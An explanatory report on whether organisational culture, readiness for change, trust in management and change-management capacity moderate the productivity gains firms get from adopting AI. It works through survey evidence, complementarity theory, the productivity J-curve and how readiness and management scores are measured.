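# Organisational culture and the returns to AI: whether readiness, trust and change management alter what adoption yields

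## What it means for an organisation to change the returns to technology

Organisational culture is the set of values, norms and assumptions that members of an organisation share about how work is done. The return to a technology is the change in performance (output per worker, profit, quality, time saved) that adopting or using it causes. Economists and management researchers have asked for decades whether culture, together with the management practices, trust and readiness for change that often accompany it, affects this return. The question has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI). Many companies now use AI, but most of them report little effect on their productivity so far, and the gains that do appear vary widely.

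### Wide use, small and uneven gains

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Samples ranged from about 600 companies in Australia to about 2,500 in Germany. Central banks ran three of the four surveys, which helped recruit chief executives and finance directors. The American and British teams recruited people by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them, to guard against the impostors who turn up in paid online surveys.

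Executives picked from a list the AI technologies their company used. On average, 69% of companies used at least one, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The executives also judged how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years, choosing among five answers from a large fall to a large rise, and about 89% chose no effect. (The 89% comes from the March revision by Yotzov and colleagues; their February 2026 abstract said "over 80%".) To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave a gain of 0.29% over the three years. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three.

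The 0.29% is an average over all companies, including those that use no AI. Only 11% reported any effect, so the average among them is about 2.6%. If all of those companies used AI, roughly one AI-using company in six reported any change in sales per employee.

These figures are executives' judgements. Yotzov and colleagues checked their panels against company accounts and national statistics, and sales and employment matched well. That is reassuring about who answered, but it does not test whether executives know what their company's sales per head would have been without AI. They would probably report a gain of a few tenths of a per cent as "no effect".

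At a conference in June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues announced plans for another wave between May and July, with Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea added. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes a newer estimate for the United Kingdom from the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which put the gain at around 0.5% over three years. The estimate comes from the same panel as the earlier British answers and is roughly double the earlier figure, though still small.

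"Using AI" is also a loose category. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the bureau's fortnightly business survey, in which 40.7% of companies with 250 or more staff reported using AI in any business function by October 2026. The figure was about 13% a year earlier, but the bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so it is unclear how much of the rise is real. The amount of use also varies. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for about an hour and a half a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most of the occupations and tasks where American workers use generative AI, fewer than half had adopted it, so people doing very similar work differ in whether they use it at all.

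Some companies have gained much more. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 built generative AI into the software its sellers use to run their businesses. They matched sellers that adopted the AI with similar ones that did not, and compared how their sales changed. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. This figure measures total sales and the 0.29% measures sales per employee, so the two are not directly comparable. The platform delivered ready-to-use applications, and small sellers probably had little to reorganise before they could benefit.

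Larger companies may have more to reorganise. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports that executives say most companies have bought AI tools for their workers without working out what to do next. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, describes organisations as still seeking more of the benefits that individual workers get. These accounts make it plausible that a better-prepared company would gain more from the same tools, but testing the idea requires defining "gain more" precisely.

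### A four-cell example

A moderator is a trait that changes the size or direction of the effect of one thing on another. One example could be organisational readiness, the extent to which members are committed to a particular change and believe they can carry it out together. The table gives invented figures for output per worker at low-readiness and high-readiness companies, some of which have adopted an AI tool and some of which have not. Within each row, adopters and non-adopters are assumed to be otherwise alike, so the difference between them is the effect of adopting.

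| | Has not adopted | Has adopted | Gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low readiness | 100 | 102 | 2 |
| High readiness | 110 | 118 | 8 |

The moderating effect of readiness is the difference between the two gains: 8 minus 2, or 6. A regression recovers the same number. Let A equal 1 for a company that has adopted and 0 for one that has not, and let R equal 1 for high readiness and 0 for low. Then

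output per worker = 100 + 2A + 10R + 6(A × R)

The product A × R is the interaction term, and its coefficient, 6, measures how much the effect of adoption depends on readiness. Because this coefficient is positive, readiness and the technology are complements, which means that more of one raises the gain from more of the other.

The coefficient could also be negative, because a tool may have little to improve at a company that already does a job well. Barwick and colleagues found something similar among the Chinese sellers they studied, where AI's savings on routine work were largest for firms that had the highest costs relative to sales before adoption. Whether readiness moderates the effect can also depend on whether gains are measured in units of output or percentages. The gains in the table are 2% and about 7.3%, so readiness moderates the effect on both measures. Had the ready companies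 gone from 110 to 112.2 instead, their gain would have been slightly larger in units but the same 2% in percentage terms.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that "culture matters for AI" may mean that culture predicts who adopts it, that culture improves performance by itself, or that culture moderates the returns to AI, meaning that it changes the effect of adopting.

The left-hand column of the table shows the direct effect of readiness on performance. Before adopting AI, ready companies produce 110 per worker and unready ones produce 100, so this difference of 10 does not depend on AI.

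The table does not show how many companies fall into each cell, so it does not show whether ready companies are more likely to adopt AI. Suppose that 60 of every 100 ready companies adopt it and only 20 of every 100 unready ones do. Readiness would then strongly predict adoption, even if every adopter gained exactly 2. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *More than just plug and play*, where British companies with higher management scores in 2020 were more likely to have adopted AI by 2023. They also report that adopters went on to have faster productivity growth. Neither result is evidence of moderation, which would require showing that well-managed adopters gained more from AI than badly managed ones did.

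A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters mixes the three claims together. Take 100 companies of each kind, with the adoption rates just supposed. The 80 adopters average 114 in output per worker and the 120 non-adopters about 103.3, a gap of 10.7. Adoption accounts for only 6.5 of that gap. The other 4.2 arises because most adopters were ready companies, which were more productive to begin with. Among real companies, Yotzov and colleagues also found that the more productive ones are more likely to use AI.

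Looking only at adopters introduces a different error, because it ignores where each group started. A researcher would find ready adopters at 118 and unready ones at 102, and might attribute the whole gap of 16 to readiness raising the return to AI, although 10 of it existed before adoption. If ready adopters had reached only 112, both groups would have gained 2 from the tool, and the gap would still have been 10. A survey that asks only AI users about their culture and current performance therefore cannot establish moderation, even with a large sample.

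Even a well-measured interaction of 6 does not show that readiness causes the larger gain. Ready companies may also have more skilled staff or cleaner data, and either could be the reason they gain more from the tool. A manager deciding whether to spend money on readiness needs to know whether raising it would raise the company's gain, not just whether companies with high readiness gain more.

### Moderators and mediators

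A mediator is a step through which an effect passes, as when AI changes learning and learning changes performance. Training can be either a moderator or a mediator. It is a moderator if a company that had already trained its staff gains more from a tool than one that had not. If buying the tool leads a company to train its staff, and the training raises output, then training is a mediator. Similarly, trust in management can exist beforehand and affect how willingly workers take up a tool, or it can rise or fall because of how the company introduced the tool.

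Mediation and moderation can also occur together. Suppose that each weekly hour of using the tool adds 2 to a worker's output, and that workers use it for one hour a week in unready companies and four in ready ones. The gains are then 2 and 8, as in the table. Hours of use are the mediator, because adoption leads to use and use leads to output. Readiness determines how much workers use the tool once it is adopted, which makes it the moderator.

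In this version of the example, each hour of use yields the same gain in both kinds of company, so readiness changes the return to adopting the tool but not the return to using it. The difference between 2 and 8 matters financially to an executive who has paid for licences that nobody opens, but the example does not support the view that a good culture turns a given amount of AI use into better results. Studies that record adoption as a yes or a no cannot distinguish these two effects, and the distinction probably matters because much current use is shallow.

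Published work does not always keep the vocabulary straight. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity gain. They name five human and environmental factors that "moderate" the effect, among them the structure of the organisation, workers' incentives and the learning curve, and then write that the same factors "mediate" it. Their algebra is clearer. They define an organisational effectiveness factor

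Ω = ω_C × ω_I

where ω_C is the degree to which the hierarchy lets AI expertise reach the people doing the work, and ω_I is the degree to which those people have good reasons to use AI fairly and well. Both lie between 0 and 1. With values of 0.8 and 0.5, Ω is 0.4, and the company gets the benefit of only 40% of the AI expertise it has on paper. A multiplier of this kind is a moderator. The learning that workers do after a tool arrives looks more like a mediator. And because Ω cannot exceed 1, the organisation in this model can only hold AI back from its potential. Cho and colleagues assume this form; they do not estimate it from company data.

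### Culture and its neighbours

Culture is shared and largely unwritten, which makes it hard to observe. An innovation-oriented culture, which favours experiment, tolerates failure and rewards new ideas, matters especially for new technology. Management practices are related to culture but distinct from it. They are observable routines such as monitoring, target-setting, promotion on merit and dealing with poor performance. Two companies may both review their targets every Monday, one because its staff like to argue from evidence and the other because head office requires it.

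Economists also use the term "organisational capital" for the accumulated value of a company's practices, routines and structures, which they treat as an input to production alongside machines and labour. Coyle and colleagues note that organisational capital is broader and less visible than management practices, which are specific activities. They nonetheless follow the custom of their field and use the terms interchangeably for what their survey measured. This is convenient, but it can make a finding about target-tracking sound like a finding about the whole character of a company.

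Readiness is specific to each change. A hospital's staff may be ready for a new rota but not for software that reads scans, although the hospital's culture is the same in both cases. Change-management capacity is an organisation's skill at planning and explaining a change in how it works, training staff for it and following it through. Good change management can produce readiness, but staff may also be ready with little help from management, for instance because they had been asking for the tool.

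Trust in management is workers' willingness to rely on their employer's intentions and competence. Trust in an AI tool is their willingness to rely on its output, and more of it is not always better, since some of that output will be wrong. A claims handler at an insurer may find an AI tool's drafts accurate and still suspect that the employer means to cut jobs with it. More evidence of accuracy would not ease that suspicion, which has some basis. In the four-country survey, American executives expected AI to reduce employment at their companies by 1.2% over the next three years, while American employees, answering the same question, expected a rise of 0.5%.

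Readiness, trust and change management are hard to separate in surveys. A worker who agrees that "my manager explained why we are bringing in this tool" is describing change management, but is probably also more inclined to trust management and more ready for the change, so a study that credits readiness may have measured the effect of trust. Organisational traits can also move in opposite directions. Close monitoring raises a company's score for management practices but may well lower its workers' trust.

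## Why the same technology might pay more in some organisations

The four-cell example assumed that readiness and an AI tool are complements. There are theoretical reasons to expect this in real companies, and others to expect the opposite.

### Practices that pay only in combination

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, modelled a change then under way in factories, where flexible companies making many products were replacing mass producers. The new companies differed from the old in equipment, organisation and strategy all at once. The two economists took the argument further in *Complementarities and fit* (1995) and set out the general theory in an essay on Japanese business, *Complementarities and Systems* (1994). For two yes-or-no choices, let f(1, 0) be the performance of a company that has made only the first. The choices are complements if

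f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) ≤ f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)

that is, if the first choice adds at least as much when the company has also made the second. In the four-cell table, with adoption as the first choice and readiness as the second, the left side is 2 and the right side is 8. Complementarity is symmetric: if readiness raises the gain from AI by 6, AI also raises the gain from readiness by 6.

Under this condition, a change can do harm when a company makes it without the others. Suppose a factory with single-purpose machines and a narrow product range makes a profit of 100. Switching only to flexible machines lowers profit to 92, because the factory pays for flexibility it does not use. Widening only the product range lowers it to 85, because the old machines stand idle at every changeover. Making both changes raises it to 120. A manager who tried one change at a time would reject both, and the trial results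 would justify that decision. Milgrom and Roberts use this reasoning to explain why foreign companies that copied single Japanese practices often failed, while some that copied many together succeeded. They add that most companies cannot change everything at once, so a sound reform may worsen results at first, and the company may abandon it for that reason.

Complementarity also explains why practices come in clusters. When flexible machines get cheaper, more factories buy them. Those factories then gain more from offering a wide product range, and a wider range raises the return to flexible machines. Companies therefore tend to adopt either most of a set of practices or few of them.

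*The Extroverted Firm* (Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 2011) found that companies were more productive when they combined information technology (IT), decentralised decisions and attention to information from outside the company. Companies with only one or two of the three were no more productive than companies with none. If that is right, a study that looked only at IT and decentralisation, in a sample where few companies paid attention to outside information, would find almost no interaction between them. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European companies covering 1992 to 1996, also found that piecemeal changes brought little benefit, except for IT, which seems to have brought benefits in that sample even without the other changes.

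The complement to a new technology is whatever fits that technology. It could be a routine procedure, and the theory doesn't require it to be "good culture" in general. For example, an AI tool that prepares loan decisions in minutes will save a bank little time if every loan still waits for a weekly committee.

### A production function with organisation in it

Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2007), in *Americans Do I.T. Better*, wrote complementarity into a production function, an equation that relates a company's output to its inputs. With simplified lettering, it is

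Q = A × O^d × C^(α + σO) × L^(β − σO) × K^γ × M^μ

Here Q is output, C is IT capital, L is labour, K is other capital, M is materials and A is general efficiency. O measures the management or organisational capital that might complement IT. The exponent on C is the output elasticity of IT capital, the percentage by which output rises when IT capital rises by 1% and other inputs stay the same. It equals a base value, α, plus σ times O. If σ is positive, organisation and IT are complements.

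The table shows the effect of 10% more IT capital if α is 0.04, σ is 0.02 and the average company scores 0 on O.

| Organisation score, O | Elasticity, 0.04 + 0.02 × O | Rise in output from 10% more IT capital |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | about 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.04 | about 0.4% |
| +1 | 0.06 | about 0.6% |

The size of σ can be interpreted only if the scale of O is known, because doubling every O score halves σ. The example also leaves out the direct effect of organisation, O^d, because that term does not work with scores of zero or below. Bloom and colleagues allow d to be zero, in which case organisation would matter only through IT.

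This model covers all three claims about culture. The exponent d represents the direct effect on performance, and σ represents moderation. The claim about adoption follows from σ, because better-organised companies should buy more IT if they get more from it. Bloom and colleagues test that prediction with a separate equation for IT per worker. Higher adoption by well-organised companies is therefore consistent with complementarity, though it could have other causes.

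Bloom and colleagues found that σ was positive in their European data, which they explain by the way IT changes employees' daily work. They cite American banks in the 1980s. Cash machines reduced the need for tellers, while personal computers allowed the remaining staff to sell mortgages and insurance on the branch floor, which had been the manager's job. Regional managers could monitor branches from a distance, so the banks needed far fewer branch managers. A bank that could not move people, retrain them, promote the good sellers and let staff make more decisions would have gained less from the same machines. Bloom and colleagues treat such management practices as more or less fixed in the short run.

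### Why measured returns may fall before they rise

In the British sample that Bloom and colleagues used, IT capital averaged about 1% of output. At that ratio, a company with output of £100 million has £1 million of IT capital, and the middle row of the table implies that adding another £100,000 would raise output by £400,000 a year. One explanation for such a suspiciously high return is that the equipment comes with a much larger investment that nobody records.

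*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) sets out a theory of this hidden investment for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, computers and AI, which have many uses and keep improving. To benefit from one, a company has to redesign processes, train staff and build up managerial experience. These are valuable assets, but they mostly do not appear on a balance sheet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that $1 of a company's computer capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of its stock-market value, although the margin of error was wide.

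Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a week, and ten of them are assigned to spend a year redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return to their old jobs, the new processes raise output to 115 units with the same staff and equipment. Measured productivity is too low during the redesign because it leaves out the value of the ten employees' work, and too high afterwards because it counts the whole 15% gain as higher productivity, although part of it is a return on that work.

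For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. For one type of capital, it is

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here λ/z is the full value created by each dollar of recorded investment, and zI/Y is recorded investment as a share of output. The growth rates of investment and of the installed stock are g_I and g_K. Suppose each recorded dollar brings two hidden ones, so that λ/z is 3, and recorded investment is 2% of output. If investment grows by 30% a year and the stock by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.2 points. The error disappears once both grow at the same rate. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculated that counting the hidden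 investment linked to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

The early fall may not be only an accounting error. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the initial losses they found at factories using AI mainly to real disruption, as more half-finished goods piled up and some workers lost their jobs.

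On either account, the results of a study depend on how long after adoption it measures returns. A company that reorganises thoroughly spends more at the start than one that only buys licences, so it may look worse in the first year or two, even if it later gains much more.

### How each trait could raise the return

Readiness has the most developed theory. *A theory of organizational readiness for change* (Weiner, 2009), written about health care, divides it into shared commitment and shared confidence, which Weiner calls efficacy. Commitment depends on how much people value the change, though their reasons may differ. Efficacy depends on whether they know what the change requires, think they have the resources and judge the circumstances favourable. People who are ready start sooner, try harder, persist through setbacks and help each other beyond what their jobs require. Weiner's example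 is a register of diabetes patients at a community health centre. Ready staff use it skilfully and consistently, while unready staff use it sporadically or only enough to comply.

In Weiner's account, a change must be used well to bring a benefit, but good use does not guarantee one, because a badly designed change will fail however well people carry it out. Staff confidence can also be misplaced. The theory applies best where people depend on each other's work. It applies less well to simple practices that one person can take up alone, such as a doctor checking diabetic patients' feet. Much present use of AI is probably closer to the foot check, since one person can benefit from drafting a letter with a chatbot whatever colleagues do. Shared readiness should matter more when AI changes how work passes between people.

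Trust in management could affect whether a company benefits from the time AI saves. Suppose a tool saves an analyst four hours a week. The analyst can tell a manager, who finds other work for those hours, or say nothing and have an easier week. An analyst who expects honesty to lead to redundancies has good reason to say nothing. The company's return then depends on trust even if every analyst uses the tool equally well, so trust can change the return to using AI as well as the return to adopting it. Trust may also make staff more willing to take on decisions that managers delegate, because they do not expect to take all the blame if one goes wrong.

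Sadun (2026) writes in *How to put AI to work in your organization* that companies need their experts to help train AI systems, but experts may see this as giving away what makes them valuable, and may resist or even sabotage the project. A promise of job security is not always enough. Sadun followed a bank that automated routine branch work, promised not to lay anyone off and asked staff to spend the freed time on more complex work such as loans. Productivity rose, but the staff stayed with the easy tasks. Sadun believes they were not prepared for the harder ones, especially the long-serving employees.

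Some evidence links trust to better performance in general. Chicago Booth's *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance* summarises research finding that companies did better where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical, while the values that companies proclaimed appeared irrelevant. This finding concerns trust's direct effect on performance, not whether trust changes the returns to AI.

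Norms that favour experimentation matter because a general-purpose tool doesn't come with a list of its best uses. Someone has to find them, and most attempts will fail. Sadun studied a multinational that gave an AI assistant to its whole sales force. Over 20% of the staff used it at first, but within weeks only about 5% did. The sales engineers had quotas to meet, and using a tool that did not yet work well took time away from selling. The company then started again with a small group of willing testers. Targets and rewards for performance raise a company's score for management practices, but here the quotas discouraged experimentation, which suggests that good management is not a single quality.

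Companies that manage change well should adjust faster. A company that can retrain staff, redesign jobs and alter approval rules at about the same time spends less time partway through the change, where the factory with new machines and an old product range earned 92, and is less likely to give up at that stage. Some of this advantage should be temporary, since slower companies may catch up a few years later.

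### Why a well-run company might gain less

A strong culture can make it harder for a company to change. Sørensen made this case in 2002, and *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) describes the research before responding to it. People who agree about how to do things need less supervision and produce more consistent results. Sørensen found that companies with strong cultures performed more reliably in stable conditions. In volatile conditions this advantage disappeared and could reverse, because the same agreement made it harder for companies to adapt. If AI changes how people should work, companies with strong cultures may be slow to benefit from it.

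Chatman and colleagues reply that the result depends on what people agree about. They separate the content of a culture's norms from how widely members agree on them and how intensely they hold them. At Intel, for example, following the strong norm of "constructive confrontation" meant arguing with colleagues, so conformity did not make everyone behave alike. Large high-technology companies that combined broad agreement with an intense norm of adaptability performed better three years later than the rest. This answers the claim that strong cultures must be rigid, but it is again a direct effect, since the study did not compare adopters of a technology with non-adopters.

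Excellent routines can also clash with a new tool. McElheran and colleagues contrast two ways for a factory to deal with uncertain demand. Lean manufacturers wait for orders, hold little stock and rely on workers to handle problems as they arise. Other manufacturers forecast demand and hold stock in case the forecast is wrong. Much industrial AI makes predictions, which are more obviously useful to manufacturers that forecast. A very well-managed lean factory may have less use for it, or may damage what already works by trying to fit it in. McElheran and colleagues found that older factories adopting AI tended to drop structured management practices that had served them well, which accounted for about half of those factories' productivity losses.

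Milgrom and Roberts' own theory supports this objection. Changing one practice disrupts the others more in a company whose practices fit each other closely than in a loosely organised one. *A Review of the Empirical Literature on Complementarities in Organizations* lists such barriers to change among the drawbacks of complementarity.

The third objection applies more to AI than to earlier technology. Good management gets information to the right people, combines different kinds of expertise and keeps work moving. If AI can do these things itself, it will be worth most to companies that do them badly. Suppose management supplies m units of coordination, AI supplies a units, and output is 100 × √(m + a), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. One unit of coordination from AI then raises output from 100 to about 141 at a company with m = 1, but only from 200 to about 224 at a better-managed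 company with m = 4.

There is already some evidence for substitution within companies. In experiments at a consumer-goods company, Sadun found that individual research or marketing experts working with AI had ideas as good as those of human teams that combined both fields. A company whose departments never talk to each other would gain more from using AI this way than one with good teams. Sadun also notes that some large banks have begun to use AI systems that direct other AI agents. As such systems improve, they could take over more of the coordination that now requires managers.

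Sadun still expects management to matter at least as much for AI as it did for earlier IT, because companies have to discover for themselves where AI is useful. AI is also likely to replace only part of what management does. It may schedule a department's work and combine its expertise, but staff will still want their employer to tell them who will keep their jobs and who will benefit from the time saved. Better AI could therefore make trust more important, even as it makes skill at coordination less important.

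### The sign of the interaction

These arguments lead to different predictions about the interaction term.

| Argument | Predicted sign | Where it should be clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary practices | Positive if the practice fits the tool; near zero if another necessary practice is missing | Companies that change several practices together |
| Readiness | Positive | Work in which people depend on each other |
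| Trust in management | Positive | Jobs in which only the worker knows how much time AI saves |
| Experimental norms | Positive | Tools whose best uses are not obvious |
| Change-management capacity | Positive, partly fading with time | The first years after adoption |
| Hidden investment (J-curve) | Possibly negative at first for companies that reorganise most, then positive | Studies that follow companies for several years |
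| Rigid culture | Negative | Tools that require new ways of working |
| Clashing routines | Negative | Older companies with closely fitted practices |
| Substitution | Negative | AI that plans and coordinates work itself |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same company, and their effects could cancel out. An average interaction near zero might mean that organisation makes no difference, or that it helps some companies and hinders others. The predictions also change with the technology. If AI takes over more coordination as it improves, a positive σ estimated from data on 1990s computers would be a poor guide to the value of good management now.

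## Measuring culture, readiness, trust and change-management capacity

To estimate σ in the production function that Bloom and colleagues used, a researcher needs a value of O for every company. Some researchers give employees or managers questionnaires, some interview managers and score the answers, and others count words in documents. A company that scores well by one method won't necessarily score well by another.

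### Culture questionnaires

Much research on culture uses Quinn and Rohrbaugh's Competing Values Framework. *The validation of organisational culture assessment instrument in healthcare setting*, a Vietnamese study, describes the framework's two dimensions. One runs from flexibility to control, and the other from a focus on the organisation itself to a focus on rivals and the outside world. Together they give four types of culture: clan (flexible and inward-looking), adhocracy (flexible and outward-looking), hierarchy (controlled and inward-looking) and market (controlled and outward-looking). Adhocracy comes closest to an innovation-oriented culture.

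The Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument turns the framework into scores. On each of six topics, such as leadership or what counts as success, employees divide 100 points among four statements, one for each type of culture. They do this once for the organisation as it is and once as they would like it to be. Researchers then average the points for each type. The four scores add up to 100, so an employee who gives ten more points to adhocracy must take them from the other types. A high adhocracy score therefore means that a company puts innovation ahead of its other values, but it doesn't show whether the company values innovation more than another company does.

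Researchers disagree about whether employees' answers separate the four culture types. Heritage, Pollock and Roberts (2014), in *Validation of the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument*, found the expected four groups in answers from 328 Australian employees, and three of the four types were related to job satisfaction as they had predicted. Helfrich, Li and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing an organizational culture instrument based on the Competing Values Framework*, tested a similar questionnaire on staff of the American veterans' health system. The items for three of the types, including the innovative one (adhocracy), largely merged into a single factor. *Spanish Adaptation of the Organizational Culture Assessment Instrument* also reports difficulty transferring the adhocracy type. A high innovation score may therefore partly reflect a good general opinion of the employer.

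Other scales measure only one kind of culture. *Innovation, Market Orientation, and Organizational Learning* (Hurley and Hult, 1998) used statements about whether an organisation readily accepts technical innovation and whether it penalises people for new ideas that fail. *Toward the development of a big data analytics capability* (Gupta and George, 2016) measured data-driven culture with statements about, for example, whether the company bases its decisions on data rather than instinct.

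Some of these items overlap with the outcome researchers want to explain. Managers who have built AI into their company's decisions will almost automatically agree that the company relies on data, so a finding that data-driven companies get more from AI is partly true by construction. The item about penalties for failed ideas is much less affected, because it describes a norm rather than the use of a technology. Measuring culture before adoption also reduces the problem.

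### Readiness scales

*Organizational readiness for implementing change* (Shea, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) presents a questionnaire, usually called ORIC, based on Weiner's theory of readiness. Employees rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Five concern commitment, for example that people who work there are determined to implement the change, and five concern efficacy, for example that they feel confident they can coordinate the tasks. The statements describe the group rather than the respondent because Weiner treats readiness as something members share.

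The questionnaire worked well in the laboratory. Students read one of four descriptions of a hospital and answered as they thought its staff would. The description they read explained 72% of the variation in commitment scores and 51% in efficacy scores. Shea and colleagues then surveyed staff of international aid organisations about using mobile technology to monitor health programmes. Across the ten organisations with enough respondents, the employer explained only 9% of the variation in commitment and 2% in efficacy.

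Yet in eight of the ten organisations, colleagues agreed closely enough to justify averaging their scores. Both results can be true if nearly everyone in every organisation answers about 4 out of 5, because colleagues then agree but the scores do little to separate ready organisations from unready ones.

These percentages determine how many people a researcher needs to ask. If a share s of the variation lies between organisations, the reliability of an average over k respondents is

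reliability = k × s / (1 + (k − 1) × s)

A reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, requires about 24 respondents per organisation if s is 0.09 and about 115 if s is 0.02. With a single respondent, reliability is only 0.09 or 0.02. Ten organisations are too few to estimate these numbers precisely, but the results support Shea and colleagues' warning against letting one person, such as the chief executive, answer for everyone.

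Holt and colleagues published a different scale in 2007, *Readiness for Organizational Change*. Its four parts cover whether the change is appropriate, whether management supports it, whether employees can cope with it and whether they would benefit personally. The last part concerns the individual, so a company could score badly on it even if its staff were collectively able to make the change. *Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 health-care studies and found a wide variety of measures, some of them home-made. Most of the studies measured readiness only once, although it can rise and fall during a change. The review also cites an earlier one in which 72% of readiness measures had been used only once.

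### Do readiness scores predict success?

Shea and colleagues did not test whether ORIC scores predict later outcomes. *Ready, set, go! The role of organizational readiness to predict adoption* (Van Houtven, Drake and colleagues, 2023) did, at 63 American veterans' medical centres, with one manager answering for each. The 51 centres that adopted a training programme for family carers over the following months had similar readiness scores to the 12 that did not. Among adopters, higher scores went with earlier adoption, with an odds ratio of about 2.6, but the confidence interval ran from just above 1 to about 6.

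Two recent Swedish studies used E-Ready, a questionnaire designed for digital health tools, and reached different results. In *Exploring organizational readiness for the early adoption of a digital obesity prevention programme*, Fagerström, Festin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 83 nurses and counted how many families each nurse signed up for an app over 19 weeks. None of the questionnaire's six parts significantly predicted that number. The clearest positive estimate, for readiness among colleagues, was about 10% more families per point on a ten-point scale.

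For *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity in national implementation*, Sjöberg, Ramö Isgren and colleagues (2026) surveyed 282 staff at ten labour wards before the wards introduced a digital record of each birth. They then checked how completely staff had filled in 750 of the records. The three wards with the highest readiness scores had the most complete records, and the three with the lowest scores had the least complete. This is encouraging, but smaller wards and those outside university hospitals also scored higher on readiness, and with only ten wards it is hard to tell whether readiness or such differences explain the result. The questionnaire also combines motivation with culture, leadership and capacity, so we can't tell from the total score which of them mattered.

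A readiness score may also not match what an organisation does. *Readiness to Change Over Time* (Helfrich, Kohn and colleagues, 2018) followed 72 small American workplaces in a trial of health-promotion programmes. Over 15 months, commitment scores fell by 0.29 points at workplaces that received help, while their actual effort rose by 0.73 points. Only one person answered for each workplace, and answers to the questions on efficacy were too inconsistent to use.

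All these outcomes are adoption, effort or use, not the gain from what the organisations adopted.

### Interviews and official surveys of management

Economists have put more work into measuring management practices than culture. *World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that has covered more than 13,000 companies since 2002. Interviewers telephone a middle manager, such as the head of a factory, who is senior enough to make decisions but still close to daily work. They spend at least 45 minutes asking open questions about operations, monitoring, targets and people management. For manufacturing firms, they score the answers from 1 to 5 on 18 topics, and researchers combine the scores into one standardised average.

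The interviewers do the scoring, so managers cannot pick the best-sounding answer. Interviewers normally know nothing about the company beforehand, which prevents high profits from influencing their scores. Supervisors listen to many of the calls and score them independently. Each interview costs $300 to $500. Usually 40% to 50% of the companies approached take part, far more than in most company surveys.

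Companies that score well on one topic tend to score well on the others, which supports using a single score. A second, weaker pattern is that some companies are strong at operations but weak at managing people, or the reverse, which a single score doesn't show. There is also evidence that the practices affect performance. In an experiment that World Management Survey researchers ran at Indian textile companies, free management consulting raised productivity by 17% in the first year.

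Official surveys are cheaper per company because someone at the company fills in a multiple-choice questionnaire. The US Census Bureau sent one to over 40,000 factories for 2010. The law required them to reply, and 85% did. In *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), the World Management Survey team and the bureau found that 40% of the variation in scores was between plants of the same company. A single score per company therefore misses much of the difference in how its plants are managed.

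Surveys can also ask workers about management practices. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) used an index of three questions about whether a worker's employer rewards performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. Workers' answers show how these practices look to the people they affect, but one worker may know only one department.

### How the UK score works

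Britain's official survey is the Management and Expectations Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Its score uses 16 questions in four dimensions. ONS gives each answer between 0 and 1 point and takes a simple average. The table shows the scoring for an invented company.

| Dimension | Answers and points | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement (1 question) | Works to anticipate problems: 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
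| Key performance indicators (3 questions) | Tracks three to nine: 2/3; managers review them monthly: 1/2; other staff review them quarterly: 1/3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Targets (6 questions) | Short- and long-term targets: 1; normal effort is enough to meet them: 3/4; all managers know them: 1; some other staff know them: 1/3; managers' bonuses depend on company targets: 2/5; no bonuses for other staff: 0 | 3.48 | 0.58 |
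| Employment practices (6 questions) | Promotes managers purely on merit: 1; promotes other staff partly on merit: 2/3; gives managers two to four days' training: 1/2; gives other staff one day: 1/4; acts on managers' poor performance after six months: 1/2; acts on other staff's within six months: 1 | 3.92 | 0.65 |

The points add up to 9.90, and dividing by 16 gives a score of 0.62, close to the 2023 median of 0.60. The glossary in the ONS bulletin instead describes the score as an average of the four dimensions. That would give this company 0.68, because the single question on continuous improvement would count for a quarter of the total. The published national averages fit the simple average over questions. Continuous improvement averaged 0.80, employment practices 0.64 and key performance indicators 0.42. Because 0.42 was the lowest of the four, an average of the dimensions would be at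 least 0.57, but the published mean is 0.55.

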